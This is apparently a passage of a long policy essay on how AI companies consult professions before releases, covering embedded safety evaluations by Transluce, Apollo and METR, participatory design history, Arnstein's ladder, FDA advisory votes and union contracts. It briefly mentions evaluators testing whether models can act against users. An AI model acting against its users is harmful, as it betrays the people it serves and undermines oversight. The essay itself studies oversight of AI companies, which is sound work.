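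Suppose that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones publish the sentence "we consulted experts", while 40% of sincere companies and only 5% of insincere ones publish an objection they received and the change they made in response.

| What the company publishes | Sincere companies (of 300) | Insincere companies (of 700) | Chance that such a company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We consulted experts" | 270 | 560 | 270 in 830, about 33% |
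| An objection and the resulting change | 120 | 35 | 120 in 155, about 77% |
| No objection with a resulting change | 180 | 665 | 180 in 845, about 21% |

The announcement raises confidence that a company is sincere by about three percentage points. Nearly every sincere company makes one, but insincere companies do so almost as often. Sincere companies publish an objection less than half as often as they make an announcement, but eight times as often as insincere companies do, so a published objection raises confidence from 30% to 77%. An insincere company has reasons to avoid publishing one. An objection in the company's own files can embarrass it or help someone who sues, and the company must also have a change to show.

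If a company publishes no objections, confidence that it is sincere falls only to 21%, because in this example most sincere companies don't publish them either. That might be realistic, given the practitioners' worries about reputation and intellectual property.

Publishing objections would become weaker evidence of sincerity if journalists and customers began to reward it, because insincere companies would learn to publish harmless objections. If 20% of insincere companies did so instead of 5%, there would be 140 of them alongside the 120 sincere ones, and the same evidence would justify only 46% confidence that a company was sincere.

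The signs below are evidence only of whether a company sincerely wanted answers. They don't show whether the answers changed a release, since even a cynical company may change a release because it fears a lawsuit.

### Signs of a sincere consultation

Timing is fairly easy to check when a company gives dates. OpenAI gave film studios a week's notice of Sora 2, which left little time to change anything. But early contact can also be promotional, as OpenAI's 2024 visits to Hollywood partly were. The decisions still open on the day of the meeting are better evidence of consultation. If the company gives participants a dated list of open questions, they can later compare it with the product.

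A company that chooses its own advisers can choose friendly ones, or a few people whose presence looks good. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues described this attitude with some bitterness: the company talks to some Black people, they say the product is fine, and it declares itself fair. Hand-picked advisers can still object, as all eight members of OpenAI's well-being council did to erotica in ChatGPT. Letting the profession choose doesn't guarantee independence either, because a union may have financial ties to the companies. AI companies fund an American teachers' union's AI academy, for example. A union or trade body may also overlook freelancers who don't belong to it.

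Pay is harder to interpret. The Sora artists regarded unpaid testing as exploitation, while Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, is refusing OpenAI's money for an assessment of the company's safety tests. These positions are consistent because Transluce pays its own staff, whereas an illustrator who spends a week testing software loses a week's income. Unpaid consultation therefore favours people who can afford it or who hope the company will hire them later. Paid advisers, however, may hold back criticism for fear of losing the next contract. A fixed fee, agreed in advance and payable whatever the adviser concludes, would reduce both problems.

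When advisers are free to describe a consultation themselves, outsiders don't have to rely on the company's account. The Sora testers gave their own account by breaking the company's rules. But a protest can make a consultation look worse than it was, since satisfied testers have no reason to leak anything, and nobody has published a count of how many testers agreed with the protest letter. Silence is also hard to interpret, because advisers who are allowed to speak may keep quiet in order to be invited again, and advisers sometimes want secrecy themselves, as Anthropic's security partners reportedly did.

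METR's review of OpenAI's worst-case tests of its downloadable gpt-oss models shows how advice and its results can be published. METR (2025) classed five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. In the partly addressed one, METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as high-risk, and it noted that OpenAI had not shared its thresholds or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had implemented eight of the 17 recommendations overall.

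OpenAI could thus truthfully say that it had followed most of the urgent advice, and a critic could truthfully say that it had followed less than half of the total. Counting recommendations also gives a change of wording the same weight as a change of purpose, so a company can improve its score by accepting many small requests and refusing the large one. METR did the counting here, which helps because it had no reason to flatter OpenAI by calling a recommendation minor.

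The reasons a company gives for rejecting advice help distinguish consultation from marketing if they address the objection. Court reporters might, for example, ask that a certified reporter sign every transcript. The reply "We take accuracy seriously" doesn't address that request. A more useful reply would be "A signature would add two days, and the courts we asked need transcripts the same evening", because the reporters can check it by calling the courts. However, a communications department can write a good reason after the decision has been made, and managers who refuse in one line may have argued about the advice for a week. Dated notes from the discussion would be better evidence than a well-written reply.

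Finally, it matters whether advisers were free to recommend against the release. OpenAI said it was deciding "whether and how" to deploy Voice Engine, its voice-copying model, which put that possibility in writing. Such a statement is weak evidence if the company has already booked advertising for the launch. Nor does the lack of this option prove that a consultation was marketing, since news publishers could give OpenAI useful advice on search summaries without it. The option matters most when a profession's main objection is to the product itself.

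Published objections and advisers' freedom to speak are probably the hardest of these signs to fake, because both require the company to give up some control over what the public hears. Early meetings and a well-chosen panel require it to give up less. An outsider who counts each sign as separate evidence will end up too confident, though, because a company that lets its advisers speak is also more likely to publish their objections.

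### What safety evaluators have negotiated

Organisations that test AI models for dangers have negotiated with companies over many of the same points, and some have published the terms they agreed on. These terms show what an AI company will accept when the people it invites know what to ask for.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it wanted, among other things, time to fix the problems safety assessors found before the assessors published their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a way to misuse a model, but it also gives the company time to prepare its publicity.

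In that autumn's talks over what evaluators could publish, the companies worried most about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access to some of its internal material and might carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having the company's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, so the two sides argue about redactions.

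Stan reports that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and the timing of publication and disclosure. A cooling-off period is usually a wait before someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed.

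Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week project in unusual detail. These terms are useful to compare with what OpenAI offered the artists two years earlier.

| Point at issue | Artists testing Sora | Transluce assessing OpenAI's safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A competition to have a film shown | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
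| Choice of people | OpenAI invited them | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Publication | OpenAI wanted to approve videos first | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Describing the limits | Confidential details had to stay secret | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can say if redactions affected its conclusions |
| Disagreements | No procedure reported | Transluce can go to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

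Transluce did not get unlimited freedom, but readers of its report will be able to see where OpenAI restricted it.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

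Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". Apollo soon used this right. By 4 December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A company that wanted only good publicity would have been unwise to grant that right.

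OpenAI's critics say its practice falls short of its publicity. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that under the November terms only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees the company had dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". Critics could compare the promise with the terms because both were public, which is rarely true of a consultation with a profession.

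Rules on conflicts of interest will matter most for Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. That work may improve OpenAI's models, but it is a weaker outside check than a report written for the public. Disclosing the relationship wouldn't remove the conflict, but it would let readers take it into account.

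Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's safety committee will receive the full findings. This term would be especially damaging if a company used it when consulting a profession, because the profession gives its advice before release, when the product is still internal. Actors or teachers could not publish their objections until the launch at the earliest, and if they persuaded the company to drop the product, they could never publish them.

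## What does participatory design research require?

Since the 1970s, researchers in a tradition called participatory design have studied what workers need when a new technology enters their jobs. The tradition began in Scandinavia, and its founders wanted the people who would work with a technology to share in decisions about it. By their standard, asking a profession for its opinion before a launch isn't enough. Its members also need the information and time to form their own view, and a chance to propose an alternative.

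Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, list three usual reasons for involving users in design: designers learn more about the work, users develop realistic expectations and resist change less, and workplaces become more democratic. An AI company can pursue the first two without giving up any power. Many of the Scandinavian projects mainly pursued the third.

### Metalworkers, page-makers and nurses

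In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved at its annual meeting to examine computers from the workers' side. It worked with Olav Terje Bergo and Kristen Nygaard, a mathematician and computer scientist who had come from defence research. According to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), they studied companies' planning, control and data processing from the employees' perspective.

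The project ran from January 1971 until 1973. Its main results were textbooks, training courses and technology agreements, which are contracts between a union and an employer about how the employer introduces new systems. The first of these agreements was made at the company Viking Askim in 1973. The union was meant to act nationally on what its members learned in their own workplaces.

A 1977 Norwegian law gave workers the right to be informed about the systems used to plan and perform their work, and to take part in designing them. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace this law mainly to an earlier programme run jointly by the national union and employers' federations, so the metalworkers' project deserves only part of the credit. The agreements are stronger evidence of what the project achieved. Historians are still reassessing the project, and Flatø argues in *Code for Comrades* that Nygaard's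 work with the unions had a "radically democratizing potential".

A union could bargain only over how an employer used a computer system. Suppliers had already designed the system, often in a way that left little room for skilled work. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted to help design one, so in 1981 it started UTOPIA, a project on software for laying out newspaper pages and processing pictures. About fifteen people took part, including five union members. Most of the money came from two Swedish public bodies, one of them a research centre funded by a payroll tax on employers.

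The researchers first described the proposed system in formal diagrams, but the graphic workers found these too abstract to be useful, so the researchers built mock-ups. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and colour slides that stood in for a changing screen. A page-maker could lay out a page on this equipment and notice where the process went wrong, without first having to explain the craft in words.

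In 1983 the project published its requirements for such systems, and unions used them in negotiations with employers. Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier, built a pilot version of the software, but the software failed on the market. Bødker and colleagues, who ran the project, say the image-processing part was used in production at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Bjerknes and Bratteteig say that newspapers tested the software but never used it, because Liber ran short of capital before finishing a commercial product.

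Lundin cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA's software can hardly explain the difference. Strong unions and Swedish labour law are likelier causes, though the project's published requirements may have helped in negotiations. The project's methods lasted better than its product, and software designers in many countries adopted mock-ups and early sessions with users.

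UTOPIA also served graphic workers, possibly at the expense of typists. Newspapers employed typists, mostly women, to retype journalists' articles, and that work would disappear once journalists had computers. Two researchers proposed that the typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of this idea in the work agreements that the project approved. They compare the project to a guild protecting its members' jobs.

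Bjerknes and Bratteteig ran the Florence project with Norwegian nurses from 1984 to 1987. It produced two prototypes and a small pilot system that gave nurses daily information about their patients and was meant to reduce paperwork. Because nurses share a ward with other staff, the project group also included doctors and nursing assistants.

In *The memoirs of two survivors*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe the last evaluation meeting, where the nurses found the system useful but could not fully explain why. A company that relies on written comments from professionals who have not used its product will presumably learn even less.

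The nurses kept using the system after the project ended, until the machine crashed the following year. They wanted it back, and the researchers pressed the supplier to repair it as its contract required, but the supplier never did. The nurses had too little standing in the hospital to insist. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994) concluded in *User Participation* that their project could not be said to support workplace democracy, because it had concentrated on one profession rather than the whole workplace.

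### Five conditions

Participation often ended with the project. Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992), in *Participatory Design Projects*, wrote to researchers behind 25 conference papers and examined the ten projects with the fullest replies. These projects came from seven countries and included UTOPIA and Florence. Users proved able to contribute to design, and most of the software stayed in use for a time. But workplaces usually went back to their old ways when the researchers left and took their money and equipment with them. The evidence is probably too favourable, since the researchers were judging their own work and those with failures to report had less reason to reply.

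The review adopted three requirements for participation from the Danish researcher Finn Kensing. When Clement and van den Besselaar published a further version in 1993, they added two more. The five conditions are:

1. access to relevant information
2. room to form an independent position on the problems
3. a part in the decisions
4. suitable methods for taking part
5. room for alternative technical or organisational arrangements.

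Of these requirements, an independent position is the easiest to overlook. Kensing noticed that many workers believed they knew nothing about technology and had to rely on management for information, which left them unable to act. In one of the ten projects, office workers in a Finnish ministry met weekly to work out what they needed from computers so they could explain it to their superiors. A Canadian university project paid for temporary staff so secretaries could leave their desks to take part. The nurses in Florence had no such relief from their regular duties.

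Well-meaning experts can still keep control of decisions. In a Swedish project whose purpose was to let users control development, one user told the researchers, "you do what you think is right for us and the project", and added that it was hard to dispute the decisions of people who knew more.

The last condition separates participatory design from most product testing. Suppose a company asks court reporters whether its transcription software should flag doubtful words in yellow or red. The reporters may have plenty of information and a real vote, but still be unable to propose that the software only prepare a draft while a reporter stays in the room. UTOPIA's researchers added the freedom to propose such alternatives because unions in the 1970s had found that the technology on sale often ruled out what they wanted.

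The five conditions do not specify who gets to participate, so a project could meet all of them for page-makers and none for typists. They also do not require participation to last. Clement and colleagues recommend making long-term survival a main aim from the beginning, as some Norwegian projects did with more success.

Participatory design research also depends on institutions that many professions lack. TechEquity's *Take the mic worker voice* (2025) calls collective action the most effective way for workers to gain influence, but notes that only a minority of American workers belong to a union, so it proposes other routes for the rest. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data has worked with the Trades Union Congress on AI in education, and ten unions representing education workers produced a joint statement. In its work with unions, the group found that focusing on collective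 bargaining built momentum, while covering more issues was more thorough but had less immediate effect.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, proposed a simpler measure in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Writing about city planning and anti-poverty programmes, she ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave residents. She classed the bottom two rungs of the ladder as non-participation, the next three as "tokenism" and the top three as "citizen power".

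| Rung | What participants get | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | They run the programme | None known |
| 7. Delegated power | They have the deciding say over part of it | None known |
| 6. Partnership | They negotiate and share decisions | The American teachers' union's agreement with Microsoft |
| 5. Placation | They sit on a committee that others can overrule | OpenAI's well-being council |
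| 4. Consultation | They give views, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Talks with film executives about the first Sora |
| 3. Informing | They learn what others have decided | The Sora 2 notices |
| 2. Therapy | The organisers try to correct their attitudes | None known |
| 1. Manipulation | They lend their names to a plan | What the protesting Sora artists alleged |

Arnstein ranks consultation low, on the fourth of eight rungs, because the people consulted have no power to ensure that their advice is followed. Any news publishers who told OpenAI that its search summaries were too long would be on this rung even if OpenAI shortened every summary.

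A common objection is that a higher rung is not always better. The Partnership on AI argues in a draft on stakeholder engagement that different methods suit different goals and do not necessarily form a hierarchy. A physician who spots a dangerous answer can improve a chatbot without sharing in the decision to release it. Participation also takes time. One practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) said that participants who joined in every decision would not "have a life to live". UTOPIA shows that control by one group can disadvantage another. Arnstein recognised this difficulty when she wrote that the powerless are not a single bloc.

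These are good reasons not to push every project toward more participation, but they are a weaker defence for a company that chooses the level of participation by itself. Teachers might well prefer one afternoon of consultation to two years on a committee, but someone has to ask them. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects and found none that had discussed with participants early on what their role would be.

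### What AI projects ask of participants

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of participation in AI. People do "participation as work" when they label images, click on traffic lights to prove they are human, or take photographs that end up in a training set. They can do this work without knowing it, and much of it happens without consent or pay. In "participation as consultation", a company asks selected people for their views during short projects. "Participation as justice" requires a long partnership, with frequent contact and benefits for both sides.

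This scheme helps to explain why the number of participants is a poor measure of their influence. Most of what hundreds of physicians did for OpenAI's chatbots was work in this sense, even if they were well paid. Sloane and colleagues ask companies to get participants' consent for such work, let them opt out, and pay them. They want each consultation designed for its particular setting and warn against "participation-washing". They doubt that a company can achieve participation as justice, because it makes money by selling one product in many places, while partnerships need constant attention in each place.

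Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more hopeful about participation but share the worry that organisations will co-opt it. Five of the six researchers worked at Google or DeepMind. The paper argues that nobody has made clear what meaningful participation in AI consists of, and that a project should settle who is supposed to benefit most. Asking who benefits is useful when a company and a profession want different things. For example, actors who test a video generator's filters may help its maker more than they help other actors.

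Delgado and colleagues measured how much influence AI projects give participants. They collected 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them.

| What happened in the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
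| Researchers collected preferences or values, for example in surveys or role play | 68 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants were there to help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model itself, such as what it should optimise | 8 |
| Community members stayed involved from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

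The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If participants had persuaded a team not to use AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The other rows are harder to explain this way. The leaders of these projects had chosen to call their methods participatory, so ordinary product development very likely involves people less.

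The interviews suggest that the leaders often wanted to do more. One said that by "participatory" they often meant two hours, which they argued was better than nothing. Others described managers' targets, publication deadlines and funding that might run out. Another was "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course because of what participants wanted. Groves and colleagues heard similar things in interviews with staff at commercial AI labs.

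Some projects dealt with the shortage of time by using stand-ins for participants. In one, people trained models of their own preferences to make decisions for them, because nobody could vote a hundred times a day on how to allocate resources. This is reasonable for many small, similar decisions, but a release is a single large decision, and a model trained on a doctor's past choices can't raise an objection the doctor hasn't thought of yet.

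### The trouble with general-purpose models

UTOPIA's graphic workers knew what the software was for, but a general-purpose model has no single use to discuss. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected people can shape such a model directly.

Part of the limit on participation comes from ownership. A few companies control the models and answer to shareholders, and an advisory board of outsiders gives their critics a platform. The rest comes from the models being general-purpose, and would remain even if a charity or a government owned them. People know much more about their own work than about a product meant for everyone. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high school teacher who has to say whether a model should give more weight to "being respectful" or to "conveying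 clear intentions". She could say far more about a tutoring program for her own class.

Suresh and colleagues illustrate the limit with an Anthropic project in which about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a chatbot or proposed their own. Anthropic used the resulting list to train a model, but the list kept only principles most people agreed on and left out divisive ones, such as whether the model should put individual or collective good first. Participants had no say in whether to develop the model, what other data to train it on or how to release it. Suresh and colleagues place most such exercises, along with red teaming and rating answers, in the lower half of a scale from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership.

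One proposed solution is to add two layers above the general model, where participation is easier. The "subfloor" serves a whole field, such as healthcare, and belongs to an organization such as a union, a non-profit or a local government. The "surface" is a particular tool used in a particular place.

One example is software that listens to a doctor's appointment and writes the notes. At the subfloor, patients' organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and list the errors that auditors should look for. At the surface, the doctors and patients of one clinic could decide whether they want the software in the room at all, without having to repeat the tests done at the subfloor.

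This example and the two others that Suresh and colleagues give are hypothetical, although they discussed each with an expert in the field. The American teachers' agreement with Microsoft and Anthropic comes fairly close to a real subfloor, since a union negotiated rules for one field that individual school districts can adopt. It also shows the limit of the idea, because it doesn't apply to the companies' general chatbots.

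Local refusal also helps a profession less when the harm comes from other people's use of a tool. A clinic can keep out note-taking software by rejecting it, but an actor who rejects a video generator can still appear in a stranger's video. For writers and other creative workers, Suresh and colleagues suggest pressure from the middle layer instead, where a union such as the NewsGuild, which represents American media workers, could assert copyright jointly and negotiate a licence with payment over time. That would work only if the AI company needs the licence, which depends largely on the courts.

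### Guidance from the industry's own forum

The Partnership on AI has written the most detailed guidance for companies on these questions, but its standards are lower than those of participatory design. For openly released specialised models, the minimum is a feedback channel for direct users. The Partnership only recommends seeking out people whom a system affects indirectly, or setting up a process for feeding their views into development and policy decisions. A company could therefore meet the minimum without consulting illustrators who are affected by image generators but never use them.

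In 2025, the Partnership on AI followed this with separate advice on involving the public, *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, and an interactive tool that gives product developers custom recommendations. A global task force helped to write the guidance, and a draft was then published for comment. The Partnership paid some task force members, which is consistent with Sloane and colleagues' view that participation is work. It funded the project itself, though Google paid some travel costs for a workshop.

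The Partnership on AI's draft on stakeholder engagement lists avoiding damage to a company's reputation, speeding the adoption of AI products and "general public relations" among the incentives for engagement. The draft classes asking users which chatbot personality they prefer as user testing. Engagement would also cover what might happen if people came to depend on that personality for advice about their well-being. By that standard, a company has to ask about consequences as well as features, but it can still decide alone what to do about them.

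Tina Park, who led the work, called building trust among users and affected communities "a necessary investment", according to the Partnership on AI. That may be the argument most likely to persuade a company, but it resembles the old hope that participation reduces resistance, and there is reason to be cautious about that hope. In one of the ten projects that Clement and colleagues reviewed, users in Germany who learned more about their system did not necessarily like it better, because they could see the gap between what they had asked for and what the designers had built.

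### Scoring UTOPIA and the Sora 2 notices

Comparing UTOPIA with the notices that OpenAI sent to studios and talent agencies about a week before it launched Sora 2 shows which of the five conditions a short notice leaves out. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because UTOPIA was a publicly funded research project that had years to work and no rival about to launch first, whereas OpenAI was informing companies about a finished product.

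| Condition | UTOPIA, for graphic workers | Sora 2 notices, for studios and agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Met: workers and researchers taught one another throughout the project | Partly met: OpenAI described its rules, but agencies say it told them different things |
| An independent position | Met: the workers' own union started the project, and public bodies paid for most of it | Partly met: the firms had lawyers and could compare notes, but had only days |
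| A part in decisions | Partly met: workers shaped the specification but could not make the supplier finish the product | Not met for characters, disputed for actors' likenesses |
| Suitable methods | Met: workers tried out page-making on mock-ups | Not met: OpenAI held hardly any meetings and is not known to have let the firms try the app |
| Room for alternatives | Met: designing an alternative was the purpose | Not met: owners could block characters under OpenAI's opt-out rule but could not replace the rule before launch |

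On likenesses, the agency WME had a part in the decision only if its complaint really changed OpenAI's rule for actors, which OpenAI disputes.

The studios' "partly met" for independence also reflects their own wealth more than anything OpenAI did. A studio can assign a team of lawyers to a problem overnight. A freelance animator would have needed more time and someone to ask, and OpenAI is not known to have sent freelancers any notice. A column for freelance animators would therefore probably have "not met" in all five rows.

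## Could an AI company meet these standards, and what has worked elsewhere?

An AI company could meet most of the five conditions of participatory design for a product aimed at one field, such as a tutoring chatbot for schools, but could hardly meet them for a general-purpose model that affects hundreds of occupations. Most of the five practical objections companies can raise to consulting professions before a release are stronger against giving a profession a veto than against asking for its advice. Elsewhere, the influence of professional advice is easiest to trace where advisers vote in public or where the other side needs their agreement.

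### Secrecy and speed

Showing outsiders an unreleased product can reveal a company's plans to competitors. Artists testing the first version of Sora, for example, gave the public access to it. But a company often needs to disclose only a planned rule. Talent agencies objected to Sora 2's opt-out for characters based on a description alone. When advisers need to try the product, the company can limit access to a small group bound by contract, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

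Confidentiality makes consultation worse. A union official who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can't ask members what they think, so the company hears one informed opinion and the profession never forms a view. A company that needs secrecy before launch therefore has a reason not to consult widely, but it can still consult a few people under such agreements.

Frequent releases also leave little time for consultation. OpenAI published a safety report on one version of its image generator in September 2026 and announced the next version on 4 November. A two-month consultation on each version would end at about the time the next one came out. The company could instead agree on standing rules with a profession and reopen them only when a product gains an ability that matters to that profession, such as copying a voice from a short recording. Smaller improvements, such as drawing hands more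 accurately, would not need a new consultation.

A deadline of, say, ten working days would also help, after which the company could go ahead without an answer. Without a deadline, a profession with a veto could stop a release just by not replying, so the need for speed is a stronger argument against vetoes than against advice. Companies can also delay a release when they want to, as Anthropic did for six weeks.

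### Which professions, and whose interests?

A model that can write, translate and program affects so many occupations that no company could consult them all before each release. Giving each occupation a veto would be worse. If 50 professions each had an independent 5% chance of blocking a release, the chance that none of them blocked it would be about 8% (0.95^50).

The best reply is that a company could promise to consult any profession to which it markets a product or whose work the product imitates. OpenAI knew, for example, that ChatGPT Health would affect doctors and that Sora would affect actors. This rule would still have missed teachers in 2022, because ChatGPT was not a school product when students began using it for essays. In such cases, the company has to consult the profession after the release, once it can see what people use the model for.

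Professionals also have incomes to protect, and the public may gain from a change they oppose. Doctors who insist that only a doctor can renew a prescription protect patients from mistakes, but they also protect their own work. A patient who lives far from any clinic might prefer a cheap and fairly reliable machine.

A profession with a financial motive can still be right about the facts. If court reporters warn that transcription software confuses speakers with similar voices, a judge can test the claim by listening to a recording. The AI company also has a financial motive. It can reduce the bias in what it hears by publishing the profession's reasons and asking patients, litigants or others who depend on the service the same questions. These remedies don't work against a veto, because a profession with a veto doesn't have to persuade anyone. Self-interest is therefore an objection only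 to vetoes over a whole product. An actor's right to refuse the use of her own face is much easier to defend, because it stops one use and leaves the product on the market.

The last objection is that a rival will release the product anyway. OpenAI defended Sora 2's opt-out partly by saying it had to keep up with other companies, and ByteDance's Seedance later upset Hollywood as well. If a profession persuades a careful company to wait a year, customers may go to a careless one. This is a serious argument against long delays and against giving a profession a veto over one company's releases, but a weak one against a two-week consultation or safeguards that drive away few customers. Competition also matters less when several companies accept the same terms, as Microsoft and Anthropic have done with the American teachers' unions.

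### Public votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can convene an advisory committee of outsiders, mostly medical and scientific experts, before deciding on a drug. The committee usually votes on a question such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the vote doesn't bind the agency. But the law requires the meetings to be public except in unusual circumstances, so anyone can compare the advice with the decision.

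*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares the FDA's final actions with its committees' recommendations from 376 voting meetings on drugs and other medical products between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of its final actions. In three quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter after a favourable vote, and in the rest it was more lenient after an unfavourable one. Departures were more common when the committee was divided, but they were not associated with media coverage or members' conflicts of interest.

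Daval and colleagues examined only committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA's action matched 88% of the 298 votes. Committees voted against 66 new drugs, and a year after the vote the FDA had still not approved 58 of them. For 60 of the drugs, no later committee reversed the negative vote. The FDA had approved 20 of these by November 2022, in many cases years after the vote, when new evidence may have emerged. It seldom consulted the committee again before approving them.

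Even such a complete record can't prove influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the experts may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may set up the committee to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* offers some evidence on the last possibility. Half of the participants in 88 meetings were temporary members. If the FDA had chosen them for their views, their recommendations should have matched its decisions more often than those of permanent members. The match was 87.5% for temporary members and 80.7% for permanent members, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

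A public vote makes it harder to ignore advice quietly. When all eight members of OpenAI's well-being council opposed erotica in ChatGPT, the public learned of it about two months later, from a newspaper. The FDA's advisers voted publicly and almost unanimously against Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, so their opposition was already known when the agency approved it. The approval damaged the agency's reputation. An AI company could hold public votes without any change in the law. However, the FDA's committee members judge a product's safety and benefits, and the process gives no special voice to a profession that stands to lose work.

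Another weakness is that the FDA usually decides whether to consult a committee at all. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that in September 2025 the head of the agency's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said it wanted to stop convening panels on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said. He later appeared to retreat from this, and resigned that November. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven meetings in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA went against the committee after three of the seven, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024, though seven meetings are too few to show a lasting change.

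FDA committees were voting on products again in 2026. In June, one unanimously supported a flu vaccine from Moderna (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite thin evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the July meeting, so an open vote does not guarantee good advice. On 30 September, the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members, including consumer representatives.

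### Contracts and works councils

Hollywood's writers and actors won binding rules on AI in 2023 by going on strike. Under the Writers Guild of America's contract with the studios, text generated by AI doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use a machine's draft to reduce a writer's credit. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them was generated by AI. If the guild asks, each studio must also meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the studio uses and plans to use AI.

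SAG-AFTRA's contract for actors generally requires a studio to get an actor's consent before using a digital copy of them, and to describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026. An expiry date gives a union a set time to renegotiate the terms, which a company's advisers don't have.

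These contracts bind the studios as employers. OpenAI was not a party to them, so the actors' contract did not stop it from building a video generator that could copy an actor's face. The teachers' standard goes further in this respect, because companies that make AI products signed it.

German employees have comparable rights without having to strike. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer planning to introduce AI must inform the elected works council and discuss the effects with it early enough to take its suggestions into account. If the council needs to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. This helps employees form an independent view, which participatory design requires and most consultations neglect.

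If a system can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, the employer also needs the council's agreement. When the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court interpreted the council's right to withhold agreement narrowly. It ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without the council's agreement, because the company couldn't see what they typed and so couldn't monitor them.

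A works council can influence whether and how its employer uses a chatbot, but it has no right to bargain with the chatbot's developer. Freelance translators and illustrators generally have no works council, and their clients can replace them with software without consulting anyone.

### Doctors' checks in Utah

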